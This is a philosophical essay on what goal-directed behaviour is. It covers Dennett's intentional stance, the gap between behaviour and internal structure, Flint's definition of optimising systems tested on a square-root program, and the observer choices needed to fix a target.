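# Goal-Directed Behaviour and Internal Structure: What the Intentional Stance Does and Does Not Establish

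## What the intentional stance is, and how it differs from a claim about internal structure

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, with beliefs about its surroundings and desires about how things turn out. People routinely take this stance towards one another, mostly without noticing, and also towards dogs, chess programs and sometimes thermostats. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the method under this name in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and later defended it as an account of what it is to have a belief or desire.

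The sentence "this system is pursuing a goal" can be a claim about behaviour or about internal structure. The behavioural claim is about which actions the system takes, or would take, given its observations. The structural claim is about the internal parts and processes that produce those actions, for example that something inside the system represents the goal and that the system uses this representation to choose what to do. Successful prediction from the intentional stance supports the behavioural claim. How far it supports the structural claim is a separate question, and Dennett distinguished the two claims.

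### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett's main example in 1971 was a computer that plays chess. Suppose someone wants to know its next move.

A predictor who takes the physical stance starts with the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, following the input energy through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice.

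From the design stance, the predictor ignores the physics and assumes that every part works as designed. Anyone who knows the program can work out the move by following its instructions by hand. The parts may be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole routines that generate strategies, depending on how abstractly the predictor describes the system.

From the intentional stance, the predictor ignores the program as well. The predictor works out which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of checkmate and the information the machine has about the board, and predicts that the machine will make that move.

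Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction easier but adds assumptions. Predicting a chess computer's moves from the design stance assumes that the machine is working properly, and the intentional stance also assumes that the program plays well. The choice among the stances is practical, and one person can switch between them. The intentional stance suits the machine's opponent, the design stance suits someone rewriting the program, and the physical stance suits someone repairing the machine. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, and that a human player's best hope was therefore the intentional stance.

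### How an intentional prediction works

Dennett (1981) gives the fullest account of the procedure in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. From these, the predictor works out what the agent ought to do and predicts that it will do it.

Dennett gives rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. The predictor attributes to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A person who walks into a room, for example, learns who is there but not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes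 that he seems to see one. For desires, the predictor starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a means to them. The predictor first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate as mistakes turn up.

Dennett illustrates the intentional stance with a mouse that can see a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese at another on the right. He ascribes to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, and desires to eat the cheese and avoid the cat. From these he predicts that it will go right, without using any knowledge of its brain or its history in mazes.

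The intentional stance predicts actions, each of which could be carried out by many different movements. Dennett imagines an experimenter who trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away. If the training had produced a law linking stimuli to bodily motions, the mouse would take four steps and jab at empty air. The intentional prediction is that it will take a fifth step. The stance is well suited to talk of goals because it specifies the end and leaves the means open, but this also limits what it can predict. In a typical chess position, it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, but often cannot predict which one will be played.

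### From the lectern to the thermostat

With enough ingenuity, one can attribute beliefs and desires to almost anything. In *True Believers*, Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett objects that we gain nothing by this, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

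The stance therefore has to add predictive power, and Dennett bases his criterion for belief on this. A true believer is a system "whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". Believing a particular proposition means being such a system and having that proposition among the beliefs in the most predictive interpretation of the system. The criterion does not depend on what the system is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious.

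A thermostat barely qualifies as an intentional system. Dennett begins by allowing it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The device has no concept of heat or of boilers, and its state concerns a particular boiler only because somebody connected it to that boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the most one can say is that it "believes" some unspecified A is too F or too G.

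Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. It can also choose the fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. All of this requires more internal machinery, and the more machinery there is, the fewer other jobs it could do, so fewer interpretations fit the system's internal states. The simple device could be rewired as a speed regulator without registering any difference, but the elaborate one would detect the change in its surroundings and move into a different state. With enough additions, only one interpretation remains for practical purposes, although Dennett denies that the others are ever ruled out in principle. He also denies that real representation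 begins at any particular point in the process.

The criterion therefore restricts internal structure more than it first seems to, and Dennett writes that it "puts a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". The constraint is on how much organisation the system needs and how closely that organisation must fit its environment, and it does not require a separate component for every belief. Dennett also starts with behaviour and then turns to internal states. Once the stance works for an object, we try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, and a state is a representation because of its role in regulating the object's behaviour.

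Some sympathetic readers would not apply the intentional stance to a thermostat at all. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", under which belief and desire are legitimate concepts only where they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A mouse's fifth step and its detour around a cat plausibly meet that condition. A thermostat's clicks already share a simple mechanical description, so attributing desires to it unifies nothing. On this proposal, the stance requires varied behaviour as well as successful predictions.

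### The Martians and the reality of patterns

Denying that the lectern has beliefs because we can predict it without the intentional stance faces an objection that Dennett credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could track every particle on Wall Street could calculate, days ahead, the ink marks that will report the closing Dow Jones average, without ever needing to treat anyone as having beliefs. If beliefs exist only where the stance is indispensable, then humans have beliefs relative to other humans but not relative to these Martians.

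Dennett replies that such Martians would miss something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. Countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who does not see that these motions are interchangeable has missed a fact about the market.

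He illustrates the point with a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and learn from her side of the call that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and stopping for wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate many other things first, including how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who lacks the concepts of belief and desire.

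The human relies on a pattern that holds whatever happens at the intersection. Dennett describes such patterns as "absorbing physical perturbations", meaning disturbances to a running system or its surroundings. If the first shop had been shut, the driver would probably have tried another, and the wine would still have arrived. But having a goal must involve more than absorbing disturbances, since a marble released from any point on the rim of a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom.

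Dennett calls the resulting position a milder sort of realism. Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. When people deceive or contradict themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Dennett holds that when and why this happens is also objective.

This account depends on the word "pattern", which Dennett (1991) made precise in *Real Patterns* using an idea from information theory. Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with some stray dots, a shorter message can specify ten rows of ninety dots, each alternating ten black and ten white, and then list the exceptions. A pattern is real if some description recovers the data exactly in fewer bits than the full list, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. As the noise grows, so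 does the list of exceptions, until the description saves no bits and there is no longer a pattern. Giving each picture a short name does not satisfy the test, because a scheme that can name every possible picture of 900 dots needs names of 900 bits.

For most purposes people do not need the exceptions. They can say "bars, with 25% noise", bet on the next dot and win more than they lose. Dennett thinks that everyday talk of beliefs and desires works this way, as a compact description with a tolerable error rate.

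He applies the idea to behaviour using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. This rule produces gliders, small shapes that travel across the grid, and one could in principle use gliders and similar shapes to build a computer that plays chess. Such a machine can be described in several ways, each with its own ontology, meaning the variables, categories and level of detail in which an observer, or a system, describes the world. Nothing moves in the ontology of cells, while the ontology of gliders contains objects that move and collide. Higher up there are symbols and machine states, and above those there are chess positions and threats. Calculating cell by cell gives perfect predictions but requires computing a few trillion cells through a few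 hundred thousand steps. An observer who treats the machine as a chess player can work out White's best move mentally, but the prediction may fail if the program plays badly or stray debris wrecks the machine.

### The pattern in behaviour and the pattern in the head

Near the end of *True Believers*, Dennett separates two empirical claims that he thinks people regularly confuse. The first is that describing people in terms of beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in the world. Dennett regards this as confirmed beyond serious doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour, so that for each belief we can usefully attribute, there is an internal state whose parts correspond to the parts of the sentence expressing it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a strong version of the second claim, the language of thought hypothesis.

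Dennett took the hypothesis seriously and expected some loose version of it to prove correct, because of combinatorial explosion. In attempts to build intelligent machines, increasing the range of inputs or behaviour by 10% tends to multiply the internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain copes with an almost unlimited range, so it presumably uses some compact and extendable system of representation, and human language is the only model we have of such a system. The argument rests on the lack of alternatives, and Dennett presented it as a reason to investigate the hypothesis, not as a proof.

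Someone can reject the claim about the brain and keep the claim about behaviour, because one pattern can have more than one kind of cause. Dennett demonstrates this with the bars. He made one set of pictures by printing clean bars and scattering noise over them. He made another set by starting with dots clustered loosely around five centres and repeatedly applying a filter. Each time, a narrow window three dots high lands at random, and all the dots inside it take the majority colour. Sharp edges gradually appear, although the process contains no template of a bar. "Bars with noise" is a good description of both sets. On Fodor's view, the mind resembles the first process, with clean bars printed first and noise added afterwards. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland thought the filter might be the better comparison, because the discreteness of words might give crisp edges to something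 much less definite underneath. Similarly, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

The two sets of pictures differ slightly. Printed bars almost always have edges at exactly the tenth, twentieth and thirtieth dots, while the filter sometimes puts an edge at the ninth or the eleventh. These differences are traces of the process that made the pictures, but the compact description leaves them out as noise. Behaviour may therefore contain evidence about structure that we miss when we take the intentional stance.

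Dennett put the limit more bluntly in 1971, when he argued that the success of an intentional prediction cannot confirm or disconfirm any account of a system's design, because the prediction doesn't depend on one. This is consistent with his later remark that the criterion severely constrains a believer's insides if success rules out systems too simple to behave in the required way but does not choose among the many designs that remain. He also described every use of words like "signal" or "message" in a theory of the mind as a loan of intelligence, because it presupposes something able to understand the message. The theorist repays the loan by finding a mechanism that does the same job without understanding anything.

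### Behaviour as a function, structure as an algorithm

Mathematics has an exact form of this distinction. A function is a set of ordered pairs, each made up of an input and an output, and two functions are equal if they contain the same pairs. An algorithm is a definite procedure for getting from the input to the output, and it is not part of the function. The web essay *Behavior versus structure* uses sorting as its example. The sorting function pairs every list of numbers with the same list in ascending order, so it contains the pair (4, 2, 3, 1) → (1, 2, 3, 4).

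Bubblesort computes this function by repeatedly going through the list and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. From 4, 2, 3, 1 the first pass gives 2, 3, 1, 4, the second gives 2, 1, 3, 4 and the third gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Quicksort picks one number, say the 4, puts the smaller numbers before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each group the same way. Both algorithms give the same output for every list, but they go through different intermediate steps, and quicksort is usually far faster on long lists. Infinitely many algorithms compute any given computable function, so even complete knowledge of the function is not enough to determine which algorithm is being used.

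For a system that acts in the world, the corresponding function is its policy, which maps what the system has observed to what it does. A behavioural claim describes this policy, while a structural claim describes the mechanism that computes it. The mechanism determines the policy, but many different mechanisms could compute the same policy, including a giant table of ready-made responses.

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) recounts an example in which Dennett applies this to minds. Ruth is a robot whose internal processes model those of a woman, Mary, as closely as you like. Sally is a second robot, whose program gives the same outputs as Ruth's for the same inputs but computes them quite differently. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, which would matter to a psychologist but not to someone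 predicting what Sally will do. Stich concludes that describing a system in intentional terms commits us to nothing about its workings except that they produce behaviour of the predicted kind.

Whether two systems behave alike also depends on what counts as an input. Suppose someone swaps two numbers while a sort is under way. A bubblesort that keeps going until a complete pass needs no swaps will repair damage done between passes, but quicksort does not go back to a group it has finished, so damage there remains. The two algorithms give the same output for every undisturbed list but can give different outputs when the list is disturbed mid-sort. A comparison that left out disturbances would miss this difference, which matters a good deal when asking whether a system aims at a result.

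A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or observed and those it later meets. It can occur without anyone interfering with the system. For example, a sorting program may be given a longer list than any it has handled before, and its record on short lists may be a poor guide to how it handles this one. Observers see only part of a system's policy, so two systems that have behaved identically in every observed case can still differ in others.

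Writers on AI safety disagree about how much weight to put on structure. *Behavior versus structure* argues that the danger lies in agent-like structure, because such structure guarantees agent-like behaviour in general and a sample of behaviour does not. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that draws on *True Believers*, treats internal implementation as secondary to whether something is an agent, and holds that this question has no observer-independent answer. But it also grants that knowing the mechanism seems to be the best way to predict what a system will do with unfamiliar inputs. The disagreement is therefore partly about which question the word "agent" should be used for.

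### Observer-independence and what behaviour omits

Dennett's own answer on observers is only partial. In *Real Patterns* he imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both predict her well over the long run, and each treats some failed predictions as noise. On one occasion Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Even if Brown is right, Jones can count the case as one of the expected errors, just as Brown does after wrongly predicting what she orders for dinner. Dennett accepts that both patterns may be real, that no deeper fact need decide between them, and that the choice is then up to the observer.

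Millhouse (2021) looks for a firmer test by asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of a given pattern. If the system instantiates the pattern well, a short computer program can do the interpreting. This test would count against far-fetched readings, because most of their complexity lies in the translation from system to pattern. Brown's and Jones's readings of Ella could both still pass if their translations were about equally short.

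Can we state the claim that a system aims at a target so that its truth does not depend on who describes the system or which ontology they use? If so, what would a true claim leave open about the system's internal mechanism and its behaviour in conditions nobody has yet observed?

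## Defining goal-directedness as reaching a target despite perturbation

Attempts to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds are older than the intentional stance. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1961, 1977) wanted an account to cover people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, follows Nagel in calling this kind of account the systems view, because it treats goal-directedness as a property that a system has because of how its parts are organised.

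Nagel looked for two features in the behaviour of a goal-directed system. A system is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. The biologist E. S. Russell made much the same point in 1945, in a rule quoted in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*: "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it".

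A standard example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes such systems in terms of deflecting forces, which push the system away from its goal, and restoring forces, which bring it back. A system is persistent if its restoring forces eventually balance the deflecting ones, and plastic if its restoring forces can come in many strengths and from many directions.

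Both features come in degrees, and Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose ways to measure them. Their measure of persistence is the share of moves that go towards the goal, corrected for chance:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal, and R is the share that would do so if the system moved at random. On an open line R is 0.5, so a system that makes 70 moves out of 100 towards the goal scores 0.4. Lee and McShea applied the formula to *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a gradient of an attractive chemical. Along most of the channel the score was only about 0.04, equivalent to 52 moves in 100 towards the goal.

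To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of a system's path against its starting distance from the goal, and divide 1 by the slope of the line. A system that heads straight for the goal scores 1, and one that wanders scores lower. A system can be persistent without being very plastic, like someone who advances in tiny zigzags, nearly all of which bring him slightly closer to the goal. The researcher has to choose the goal before calculating either score, and Lee and McShea set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

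### Flint's definition of an optimising system

A more recent definition expresses the same idea in terms of dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a target set of states from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction. The system must also keep tending towards the same target set despite perturbations along the way.

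Flint applies the definition to complete physical systems closed off from the outside, such as a sealed chamber containing builders, food, beds, a power source, materials and a blueprint. The target set contains the arrangements in which a house matches the blueprint, and the basin contains every arrangement of living builders and usable materials. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders replace it the next day. But scrambling the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough leaves no builders, so no house appears. Every basin has such an edge, and Flint says a system pushed beyond it "dies".

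The definition does not mention beliefs, desires or a separate agent. The builders have beliefs, but we can ask whether the chamber tends towards a finished house without attributing any to them. Once we specify the states, the target set and the perturbations, the answer depends on how the chamber behaves, not on who is watching. The definition leaves open who chooses the states and the target set.

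The target set also has to be small compared with the basin. Flint uses this condition to exclude the universe, which drifts towards maximum disorder. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is already close to maximum disorder, so the target set would fill nearly all of the basin. The smaller examples have a related problem, because the sealed chamber will eventually run out of power and decay. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power supply or requiring the tendency to last only until a stated time.

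### Disturbing a square-root program

Flint's first example is a short computer program that finds the square root of two. The program looks for the value of x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. This quantity, the objective, is zero when x² is exactly 2. The program starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly moves the estimate a little way downhill. The slope of the objective at x is 4x(x² − 2), and the step size is 0.001, so each step replaces x with

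x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. Each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error when the estimate is close to √2, which is about 1.414. The program stops when the size of the slope is below 10⁻⁸, and by then the estimate is within a billionth of √2.

Flint points out that someone can overwrite the square-root program's estimate while it is running and still get the right answer. The program calculates the slope at the new estimate and continues from there. Most software is much more fragile. If someone overwrites an important variable in a web server while it is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page.

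Flint writes that the starting estimate can be "any number whatsoever" and that the basin includes every number the computer can store. The update formula shows that the basin is smaller than this.

| Estimate overwritten with | Next estimate | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.916 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 0 | none, because the slope is zero | stops at 0 |
| 16 | −0.256 | −√2 |
| 23 | −25.484 | grows without limit |

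The objective has a second minimum at −√2, and an estimate of −1 converges to it. At 0, the local maximum between the two minima, the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and returns 0. At 16 the slope is so steep that a single step carries the estimate past both √2 and zero to −0.256, and it then converges to −√2. At 23 each step overshoots by more than the last. The estimate goes from 23 to −25.484, then to about 40.5 and about −225, and its magnitude keeps growing until the computer can no longer store the numbers.

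The bracket in the update formula becomes negative when x² exceeds 252, so an estimate above about 15.87 changes sign at the next step. The bracket falls below −1 when x² exceeds 502, so an estimate beyond about 22.4 in either direction diverges. An estimate between these values may cross zero more than once. For example, an estimate of 22 goes to −20.416, then to about 13.46, and eventually converges to √2.

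The program still satisfies the definition, but with a smaller basin. We can keep √2 as the only target and limit the basin to positive estimates below about 15.87. Or we can include both roots in the target set, and the basin then covers the numbers between about −22.4 and 22.4, except 0 and isolated values that land exactly on it. A step size of 0.0001 would raise the outer limit to about 71 but make progress much slower. Watching the program recover after its estimate was overwritten with 3 would not have revealed any of these limits.

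### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes three ways optimising systems differ. Robustness is how many dimensions of the system we can disturb, and by how much, without destroying its tendency towards its target set. Duality is how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set while leaving it an optimising system.

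A ball in a valley is robust to changes in its position and velocity. Wherever we put it between the slopes, it ends up at the bottom. It is not robust to changes of shape, since a cube would stay where it was, or to a barrier across the slope. It also has little or no duality, and a microscopic change generally won't make it roll to a different place.

Adding a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom lets the system tolerate many disturbances that would have stopped a ball moved by gravity alone. For example, the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since flipping a single bit in its memory could disable it. The system is highly dualistic because the robot is clearly separate from the ball. It is also retargetable, since reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley and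 keep it there just as robustly.

Flint imagines a tree in a sealed block of soil and air 100 metres across. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has grown as large as it can, and the basin includes a seed, a sapling and a half-grown tree. The tree is very robust. Removing a branch changes its final shape but not its tendency to grow, and a tree cut off at the base may sprout a new trunk. It has hardly any duality, because no part stands apart from the rest as the optimiser. Even DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery, and damage to the DNA in a few cells barely affects the tree's growth. The tree is harder to retarget than the robot, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once.

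The tree can recover from injuries that would permanently disable the robot, so robustness doesn't require a separable controller. This leaves open whether some kinds of robust behaviour require an inner planner. The robot's retargetability gives more of a hint about its internal structure, because changing one small part redirects everything the system does.

### Billiard balls, a satellite, a bottle cap and a liver

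Whether billiard balls bouncing around a table count as an optimising system depends on the target set. Flint says they do not, because if we move one ball a few inches, they all come to rest in different places, so there is no arrangement to which they return. That is correct if the target is a particular arrangement. But friction stops the balls wherever we nudge them, and the states in which every ball is at rest form a tiny part of all the combinations of position and speed. The table therefore meets the definition if the target set is "everything at rest". Flint also claims that the table has no robust dimensions at all, but the speeds of the balls are robust.

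A satellite is a better negative example. If we push it slightly, it enters a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Later in the same essay, Flint lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a repeating path that a system settles into, which would make it an optimising system. The earlier verdict is right for an ideal orbit, which does not draw in nearby paths as a stable limit cycle does. An orbit can still be stable in the weaker sense that a small push leaves the object close to its original path. *(Structural) Stability of Coupled Optimizers* (Bricman, 2022) gives the example of the Earth, which stays in its orbit around the Sun when a small asteroid hits it.

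The bottle cap and the liver are counterexamples to a different kind of definition, on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan observes in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* that a cap keeps far more water in a bottle than there would be without it, although it is only a rigid object. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the basin is no larger than the target set. Both consist of the states in which all the water is inside the bottle, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

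A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. This cap would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including some where people tried to remove it. If it could also put itself back on, the basin would include states in which it was off, and the system would pass Flint's test.

Filan's liver example is a harder case. Without his liver he would be dead and earning nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would leave him with more money. Yet it seems absurd to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, whose target set contains the states in which the balance is high. There need not be an answer to whether the liver is "the optimiser", just as there is no answer to whether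 a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

This avoids the absurd verdict, but it does not give Filan the definition he wanted, one that would let someone inspect an algorithm and decide before running it whether it was optimising. He thought such a definition should refer to the algorithm's internal details, whereas Flint's describes what the whole system tends to do.

Filan later found that comparing outcomes with and without a system can also miss real optimisers. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which a person acts by choice but a backup would have brought about the same act anyway. In an analogous case, a robot is pushing a ball to the bottom of a valley, and a second robot will take over if it stops. Removing the first robot doesn't change where the ball ends up, even though that robot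 is clearly working towards the result. On Flint's approach, the robots and the ball form one system, and the backup makes it more robust.

### Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power

Twelve years before Flint's essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a criterion based on how improbable an outcome is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an agent's ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure of the size of the space of outcomes. We count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that happened and divide by the total number. The result is the probability of doing equally well by picking at random. Optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that probability:

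Optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Suppose a robot can put a vase on any one of 1,024 squares. If the vase ends up on the square the robot ranks first, the robot has exerted log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of optimisation. If it ends up on the square ranked third, three squares are at least as good, and the figure falls to log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits. This graded scale suits goals such as making money, where there is no natural line between reaching the target and missing it. Flint's definition needs such a line because it relies on a target set.

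The two criteria can disagree. Someone who wins a million-ticket lottery with a single ticket has an outcome worth about 20 bits, but has no tendency to win if the draw is repeated. The score for a marble at the bottom of a bowl depends on the baseline, which is what we assume would happen without optimisation. The score is high if the baseline treats every position in the bowl as equally likely, but close to zero if it includes gravity and friction, since the marble was then bound to end up at the bottom. Flint avoids choosing a baseline by asking where the system goes from other starting points, but still needs some measure of size to call the target set small.

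Yudkowsky also needs to know what the agent prefers, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if we decide afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. He therefore requires that the hypothesis of a mind with certain preferences shorten the description of future events by more than the length of the hypothesis itself. He presents this as a test of when to take the intentional stance, and adds that there must be no better description that makes talk of optimisation unnecessary. For example, a coin that always lands heads gives us no reason to say that it wants to. He acknowledges that this condition depends on the observer's knowledge, since a sufficiently powerful mind, like Dennett's Martians, could predict people as we predict machinery.

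Even when a score is high, we need to know how likely the outcome would have been with an optimiser present before we can tell whether one was at work. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if every optimiser in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none was present.

### Whether the perturbation clause is redundant

A review published with *The ground of optimization* objects that the final clause of the definition adds nothing. If the system reaches the target set from every state in its basin, then a perturbation within the basin only moves it to another such state. Nobody expected the system to survive a perturbation that pushes it out of the basin. On this view, an optimising system is what dynamical systems theory already calls a system with an attractor, as Flint largely accepts. Lee and McShea similarly say that we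 can understand persistence as the tendency to move towards the goal from any point.

The objection holds for a single perturbation to the system's state. Overwriting the square-root estimate with 3 halfway through has the same effect as starting the program at 3. But if someone resets the estimate to 3 after every ten steps, it never gets near √2, even though it never leaves the basin. A large basin guarantees recovery only if the perturbations eventually stop or are weak enough for the system to make progress between them.

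Some disturbances also change the rule by which the system moves. Bricman distinguishes stability, which concerns disturbances to the state, from structural stability, which concerns changes to the dynamics. In the square-root program, a basin calculated for a step size of 0.001 does not account for changes to the step size. Doubling the step size to 0.002 leaves √2 as an attractor but reduces the basin's outer limit from about 22.4 to about 15.9. Once the step size exceeds 0.125, √2 is no longer an attractor, because correcting even a very close estimate overshoots √2 by more than the original error.

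Flint could include the step size in the state, since it is stored in the same computer. For one-off changes this makes the clause redundant again, but the basin then consists of combinations of estimate and step size. The clause is most useful as a reminder to say which disturbances the claim covers, and whether they happen once or recur.

### Whether every attractor has a goal

A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many starting points and returns there after a push. It is therefore plastic and persistent, and an optimising system on Flint's definition. A pendulum slowing to rest also qualifies, as do many other processes that settle into equilibrium. Nagel worried that a concept that applied to nearly everything would be superfluous, and added a condition called orthogonality. It requires the variables that govern the system to be independent, so that within limits the value of one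 is compatible with any value of the others.

Bedau tests several versions of this condition and finds that none works. If the system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the band's length changes with the temperature. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the restoring forces to coordinate excludes this pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood.

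In response to criticism, Nagel proposed that the balance between deflecting and restoring forces must come from the way the system is organised. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau replies that smashing a bowl also stops it from returning the marble. He doubts that complexity helps either, and describes a pair of linked pendulums with a balloon, an electromagnet powered by a waterfall, and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This mechanism is extremely indirect but has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

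Bedau suggests that the marble's behaviour is not goal-directed because it lacks value. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would roll in the same way, but its movement would be good for the animal and would form part of a goal-directed system. This explains why the same motion can seem purposeful in one setting and not in another, but it also makes goal-directedness depend on a theory of what is good for things. On this view, a system that persistently pursued something useless to everyone would have no goal, even though anyone who wanted to predict or stop it would need to know what it was pursuing.

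Another response is to count the marble as an optimising system. The research page *Defining optimization* does this, and treats agents as a more interesting subclass of attractors. Flint similarly describes a continuum from a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley under gravity to a robot that moves the ball there despite many more kinds of obstacle. Including the marble is reasonable if "optimising system" names a tendency that systems can have to different degrees. The term still excludes satellites and bottle caps, and we can compare systems by the disturbances they can withstand.

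This definition leaves out part of what people mean by an agent. The review that raised the redundancy objection argues that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming belong in the same category as a capable AI system, although they call for very different precautions.

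The definition may also exclude some goal-directed behaviour. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. No route leads to the target, so the salmon is not in a basin of attraction for it, but most people would still say it is trying to get there. People also often abandon a goal when they meet an obstacle. Okasha concludes that if goal-directed processes have something in common, it probably lies in their internal mechanisms, and that the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

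## Whether the target can be fixed without an observer's choices

Flint's definition gives a verdict only after somebody has described the system and named a target set. That involves at least five choices:

- which variables make up the state, and where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- how finely to record those variables
- how to measure size, so that one can call the target set small
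- which disturbances count as perturbations
- how long the system has to reach the target set and remain there

A box of gas is simple enough that we can vary each choice in turn. Suppose a sealed box holds 10,000 molecules, all in the left half behind a partition. Someone removes the partition, and soon each half contains about 5,000. We then describe the box using only the number of molecules on the left, and take the counts from 4,700 to 5,300 as the target set. Under this description the box passes Flint's test, because the count moves into the target range from any starting value and returns to it if someone moves 1,000 molecules back to the left.

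| Choice | Change to the description | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Follow every molecule's position and momentum, not the count | No convergence to a smaller set |
| Fineness | Make the target exactly 5,000 | The count is on target less than 1% of the time |
| Size | Compare numbers of arrangements, not numbers of counts | The target set is no longer small |
| Perturbations | Allow someone to replace the partition after herding molecules | The count stays near 6,000 |
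| Time | Require the count to stay in range for ever | All the molecules eventually return to the left |

The target set contains 601 of the 10,001 possible counts, or about 6%. But each molecule can be on either side, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements. All but about two in every billion of these have a count in the target range.

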